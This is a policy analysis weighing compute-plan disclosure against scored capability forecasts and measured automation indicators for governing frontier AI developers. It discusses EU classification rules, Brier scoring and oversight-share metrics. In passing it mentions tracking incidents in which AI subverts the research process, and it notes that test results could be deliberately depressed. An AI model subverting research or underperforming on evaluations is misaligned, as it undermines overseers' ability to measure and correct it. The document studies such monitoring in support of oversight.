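Compute disclosure could replace capability forecasts for some decisions. A government can choose which developers to supervise, estimate when to expect a new model and plan the electricity supply without knowing what the model will be able to do. But it can't learn from a compute plan whether a model will soon help someone make a weapon, or whether AI is speeding up AI research. Capability forecasts directly address the question about weapons, and sometimes the one about research, but developers have published few that outsiders could score for accuracy.

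### What each decision requires

A government can decide which companies to supervise without predicting test scores. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models, because today's systems get their capabilities from a combination of the base model, the software around it and compute. The advocacy group's later blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model intended to use at least 10^26 FLOP and that have also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would similarly cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue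 exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

A forecast adds little to such a list, because a company that large is worth supervising even if its next model disappoints. A forecast could help with exceptions, such as a large model that turns out weak or a small one that turns out strong. The spending conditions make small, strong models easier to miss, since a developer that distils a capable model for a few million dollars meets neither of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that its compute threshold will become less accurate as methods improve. It wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually to define frontier models by capability.

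The US Treasury's current rules on American investment in foreign AI companies prohibit some deals and require notice of others, partly according to training compute. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports that a rule proposed in October would drop these thresholds and ban covered investments in any covered foreign company that develops any AI system. The Treasury argues that no single measure or benchmark can currently distinguish advanced models. A government may accept a blanket ban on foreign investments, but it can't supervise every domestic start-up as closely as OpenAI, so it still needs a filter. Compute is the easiest one to apply in advance.

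To schedule tests, a government institute mainly needs dates. If the developer starts its 90-day run on 1 March, pre-training should end around 30 May, and the institute can reserve staff and computers for the summer. The developer's plan would also have to cover reinforcement learning, which could take months more. De Mooy wrote in August that the US federal review process had so far operated without defined timelines, in a period when an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. A capability forecast would help the institute choose its tests. If the developer expects a large improvement in hacking and little in biology, the institute can hire network specialists first.

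Energy planners need the site, the dates and the megawatts. A facility with the developer's 100,000 H100s needs 171 to 200 MW in total, however capable the model turns out to be. Security planners need the site and the dates too, but they also have to decide which attackers to prepare for. A forecast that the model will be able to find unknown software flaws would justify protection against foreign intelligence services, which costs much more than protection against ordinary criminals.

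Among questions about the model itself, a compute plan helps least with whether a particular dangerous skill is near. A regulator that learns of a training run ten times larger than the last has reason to expect a better model, but not one that can help with pathogens in particular. A developer's forecast can name the skill and describe how the developer's current models do on simpler tasks that lead up to it. But such forecasts are least reliable before the skill first appears, when a government would most like to have them.

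Compute plans also don't show whether AI is speeding up AI research. The developer would use the same 3.1×10^26 FLOP whether people designed the model or AI agents did most of the work. The developer could forecast how much of the work AI will do next year, but the government can also ask it to measure how much AI does now.

| Decision | Is a compute plan enough? | What a capability forecast adds |
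|---|---|---|
| Whom to supervise | Mostly, combined with spending or revenue | Grounds for excusing a large, weak model or including a small, strong one |
| When to schedule tests | Helps, by giving the dates | Which skills to test first and which specialists to hire |
| How to plan energy supply | Yes, if it includes the site and its power | Almost nothing |
| How to plan security | Helps, by showing when and where the weights will exist | How valuable the weights will be, and to which attackers |
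| Whether a dangerous skill is near | Hardly | The most direct warning available, but an unreliable one |
| Whether AI is speeding up AI research | No | An expectation for the future, while measurements show the present |

### How capability forecasts have fared

GPT-4 is probably the clearest public case of a developer scoring its own capability forecast. The prediction OpenAI published was very accurate, but OpenAI chose the programming problems, made the predictions, scored them and reported results for only one of the six groups of problems. If a regulator had held the dated predictions, it could have scored all six groups.

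Outside experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A government that relied on such a panel for warning would therefore tend to prepare too late.

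If the error is consistent, a regulator can correct for it, as it could for a developer whose runs always use more compute than planned. But the correction may not carry over to the most important decisions, because the institute's evidence is about benchmarks. Experts who underestimate scores might still overestimate how soon those scores lead to real harm. Developers could forecast better than the panel because they have the results of their own smaller training runs, which the panel lacks, but they also have commercial reasons to promise progress and regulatory reasons to play down danger.

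#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's announcement, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. OpenAI has met its goal if an intern may ask for help on most tasks, but if the intern has to finish most of them alone, the figure suggests it hasn't.

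An outsider could have judged the claim only if OpenAI had specified before September the tasks, the share the system had to complete, how much help it could receive and who would mark the work. A regulator with those terms on file could then have given the tasks to an independent evaluator.

A goal also differs from a forecast. OpenAI could move staff and chips to the project to meet its date, so its success is better evidence that it can achieve what it aims for than that it can predict capabilities it isn't aiming for. Governments are most worried about those unplanned capabilities, such as skill at designing pathogens that a model picks up from general training in biology.

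OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite a similar expectation from Altman and a 2025 prediction by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that such a system was "a few years away". Because OpenAI gives a date, people can tell when its prediction has failed, which is hard to do with "a few years". Neither prediction can be scored properly until someone defines what an automated researcher must do.

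### Asking for the compute plan alone

The best argument for asking only for a compute plan is that it would cause few disputes. The developer and the regulator might disagree about utilisation or about which experiments count, but they could settle most of this with logs and arithmetic. With a capability forecast, they could also disagree about the test, the software around the model, how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. Such choices can matter a lot. On the same puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one setup and 99.9 per cent with another.

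Disclosing compute also takes developers little extra work, because they have to plan it anyway. Forecasting capabilities properly takes more work, because it means building tests and running them on a series of smaller models. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists five areas of risk that developers should evaluate: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, offensive hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. A full forecast would need separate evidence for each.

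A large compute plan is hard to fake, because the developer needs the chips or a supplier willing to lie about them. A developer can predict an impressive model without either, and companies that are raising money have an obvious motive to do so.

A duty to disclose capability forecasts could also discourage developers from writing them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose safety-test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and that disclosure could expose them to lawsuits. A written prediction that a model may help people make weapons would likewise be useful to anyone who later sued the developer, so its lawyers might advise staff not to write such predictions down. But a developer can't respond to a compute rule by not planning its compute, because it has to order the chips.

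These are good reasons to prefer compute plans where the plans are sufficient. But the reasons don't make up for what the plans leave out, mainly the developer's methods. Small, efficient developers may also never have to file a plan.

Checking a compute plan can also give a regulator false assurance. The regulator might confirm a training run's size to within 30 per cent and feel well informed about the model's capabilities, even though models with the same compute, release date and developer can differ by 30 points on a test. It might also worry less when planned compute falls, although GPT-5 was better at programming than GPT-4.5 and probably used less training compute.

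The problem is worse when a developer understates its planned compute, because outside records are much less likely to expose an understated plan than an overstated one.

### Adding a forecast that someone scores

In a second design, developers disclose a capability forecast along with the compute plan, and the regulator stores the forecast and later compares it with the finished model. The European Union already has part of this arrangement in its procedure for developers who think their model shouldn't be classified as having systemic risk.

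#### The European contest procedure

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability and lets developers contest classifications based on it.

1. When a developer notifies the Commission that its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, it may add arguments against the presumption that the model will match or exceed the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof.
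2. To support its case, it should supply the benchmark results the model has achieved or those it forecasts, for example from scaling analyses. The Commission strongly advises adding other relevant details, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model is likely to use.
3. The Commission decides whether the evidence clearly calls the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.
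4. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the arguments.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP and predicts from smaller models that the new model will score 55 per cent on a science test where the leading models score 90 (invented figures). It has a reasonable case against the classification. The developer with 3.1×10^26 FLOP would find that case much harder to make, because its run is 31 times the threshold. Neither could rely on planned safeguards, because if a model would have the capabilities, the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk rather than a reason to drop the classification.

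The comparison with leading models also changes over time, because the Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability. A model with a predicted score of 55 per cent might have been a leading model two years ago but might be ordinary today. The developer therefore has to show how capable the leading models are as well as what its own model will do.

Under this procedure, developers must notify the Commission based on their training compute, and a capability forecast can only help them win an exemption. That gives them a reason to predict low scores. The Commission has some protection against this, because an exempted developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incorrect information. If a model predicted to score 55 per cent scored 85 per cent, the developer would have trouble arguing that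 the facts had not changed substantially.

Still, a developer that accepts the classification gives no forecast under this procedure. A company training the most capable model in the world has no reason to contest it, so the Commission may receive the fewest forecasts about the models that matter most. To use forecasts as a warning, the Commission would have to request them from every developer above the threshold.

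#### How the scoring could work

A regulator could ask for probabilities instead of single scores. For example, the developer might state the probability that its finished model will solve at least half of a named set of laboratory problems, with a given budget and given software. The regulator could then calculate a penalty, known as the Brier score:

penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the developer privately thinks the probability is 70 per cent. If it states 70 per cent, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 30 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.37. A developer that cares only about the score minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes.

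Developers also care about the duties that a high forecast might bring, so the score needs consequences. The regulator could test models from developers with poor records earlier and more thoroughly. An independent evaluator would have to do the final testing, because a developer could make its own low forecast come true by putting little effort into the test.

The regulator would need many forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgement. If a developer gives 20 predictions a probability of 90 per cent each, about 18 should come true. A well-calibrated and honest developer would have about a 1 per cent chance of getting 14 or fewer right. That calculation assumes the predictions are independent, but 20 predictions about one model aren't, because a model that is generally better than expected will exceed most of them. The regulator would therefore need results from several models before it could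 conclude much.

Regulators shouldn't fine a developer just because its forecast was wrong, since developers would respond to such fines by predicting as vaguely as the law allowed. Regulators could instead compare forecasts with a developer's internal documents to find any it knew to be false. Kolt and colleagues suggest sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, together with safe harbours that protect developers from liability arising from what they report. For voluntary schemes, they also suggest a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as they took part in good faith.

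### Adding measured indicators

The third design is for a government to ask companies for measurements instead of predictions, since some of what it wants to know about is already happening inside them. This is particularly useful for tracking the automation of AI research.

Anthropic publishes one such measurement, the R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work.

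No compute plan could have shown that change. But Anthropic defined what "leads" means and used its own models to make the ratings. If the models overrated Claude's work, the index would be too high. If the rating method stayed the same throughout, a constant bias would be unlikely to explain a rise from below 1 to 26 per cent in six months. An auditor could test the figure by having people rate a random sample of the same projects.

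Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to collect such information from every large developer. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 26 October that the group's framework would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The government was already rethinking its approach. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) reported that President Trump had set up a task force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to make recommendations. The task force was considering mandatory incident reports, which would reach the government only after something had gone wrong.

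The group's August blueprint set out a reporting scheme in some detail. Developers would file confidential reports each quarter, modelled on those that listed companies send to the SEC, and would have four business days to report a material change in between. Each report would cover:

- the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity;
- the developer's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI replaced, but only as a supplement;
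- the state of human oversight, including the share of the AI's work that people examined.

Americans for Responsible Innovation puts compute shares ahead of the developer's estimates because an auditor can check the shares. Compute shares also have this advantage over a plan for a training run, but checking them requires the kind of job records that an allocation audit would use.

The share can still mislead. Suppose a developer with 1.74 million H100-equivalents lets an AI agent start and manage a training run on 100,000 chips. If the company counts the run as autonomous work, the share rises by almost 6 percentage points. If an employee starts the run and the agent does everything else, the company might count none of it. An agent that writes all the code for the run may also use very little compute. The rules would have to define autonomous work precisely enough for two auditors to reach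 the same answer.

The oversight measure is easier to interpret. If people check 2,000 of the 10,000 pieces of work that AI agents produce, the share checked is 20 per cent. If the agents then produce 50,000 pieces and people still check 2,000, the share falls to 4 per cent. A regulator would see that the company had automated faster than it could supervise, without needing to predict what the next model will do.

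#### Which indicators to choose

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and recommend four in particular for confidential reports to governments: how compute is distributed, capital's share of research spending, how AI is used in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI subverts the research process. They argue that no single metric is perfect, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses.

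Capital's share of research spending can rise for different reasons. A hypothetical company that spends $5 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 83 per cent. That share should rise if AI agents take over work from people, but it would also rise, to 89 per cent, if chip rents went up by 60 per cent and nothing else changed. A regulator that also had figures for headcount and compute use could tell the two causes apart.

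Test scores on research tasks can supplement these figures, but they measure something different. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering rather than choosing research ideas, and that a model with a higher score may not make a real team more productive.

Several groups want the government to build up this kind of measurement. In its comment on the federal AI Action Plan, METR asked the government to lead in setting standards for how and when developers measure automated AI research, and to prepare to require reports on training runs. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress pass transparency legislation on automated AI research and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, at least $84 million a year. A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track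 how AI systems develop later models, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

The methods are less advanced than the proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that there are not yet any metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, or a body of certified assessors. It expects both to take years to build. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) likewise treats self-improvement as a challenge that California still has to address under SB 53, which relies on companies to disclose evidence and on public bodies to check it. Anthropic's index shows that a company can already produce a number, but making that number comparable with OpenAI's would be harder.

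Indicators also don't show which dangerous skills future models will have. A regulator might learn that AI does half of a company's research and still not know whether the next model will be able to design a pathogen. The regulator would still have a reason to test the company's models more often, since they might gain any given skill sooner than past progress suggests.

### Trade secrets

Compute plans and capability forecasts both contain information competitors would want. A competitor could use a compute plan to work out roughly when the next model will appear, how large it might be and which suppliers the developer depends on. A forecast that includes the scaling curve behind its prediction could reveal more, because a competitor could see how much capability the developer gets from each unit of compute, and so how good its methods are.

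Under the European procedure, an ordinary notice gives the estimated compute and how the developer calculated it. A developer that contests its classification should add its predicted scores, and the European Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, data processing and training techniques. This detail makes the forecast easier to assess, but a developer with an unusual method may prefer to accept the heavier duties that come with the classification and keep that method private.

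Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose giving different recipients different information. Developers would report upcoming training runs, including compute and data, only to the government. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, though developers would get it only if they contributed some themselves. The government could also share with each body only what that body needs. Energy planners need a site's location and power demand but not the size of the model, while an institute that tests for biological risks needs the forecast of the model's biological capabilities but not the supplier contracts.

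Under this split, a capability forecast would be harder to place than a compute plan, because it describes both a product and a risk. If a developer predicts that its next model will find software flaws on its own, companies that defend computer networks would benefit from knowing, but if the forecast were public, thieves would also learn which model to steal. The safest arrangement is probably to send the full forecast to a few officials and give defenders a general warning that doesn't name the developer.

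Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government publish an annual report with combined figures, and Chan and colleagues also suggest industry-wide totals. Combining the figures would only partly conceal each company's own, because few companies would be covered. If three developers report and the published total is 10 million chip-hours of autonomous research, one that used 4 million knows that the other two used 6 million between them. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. Publishing ranges, or publishing after a delay, would reduce the problem.

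The August blueprint would exempt the filings from freedom-of-information requests and require developers to publish summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight. The group considers this category less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public.

Under either design, outsiders can't check disclosures that are kept secret. Researchers could use satellite images to refute Musk's claim about Colossus 2 only because he had made it in public. CBS News reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has raised the same concern about the federal testing framework and urged the White House to publish it. A regulator could keep plans and forecasts confidential at first, then publish them a year or two after each model's release, when competitors would gain less from them. Outside researchers could then score the forecasts and compare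 the compute plans with what the developers did.
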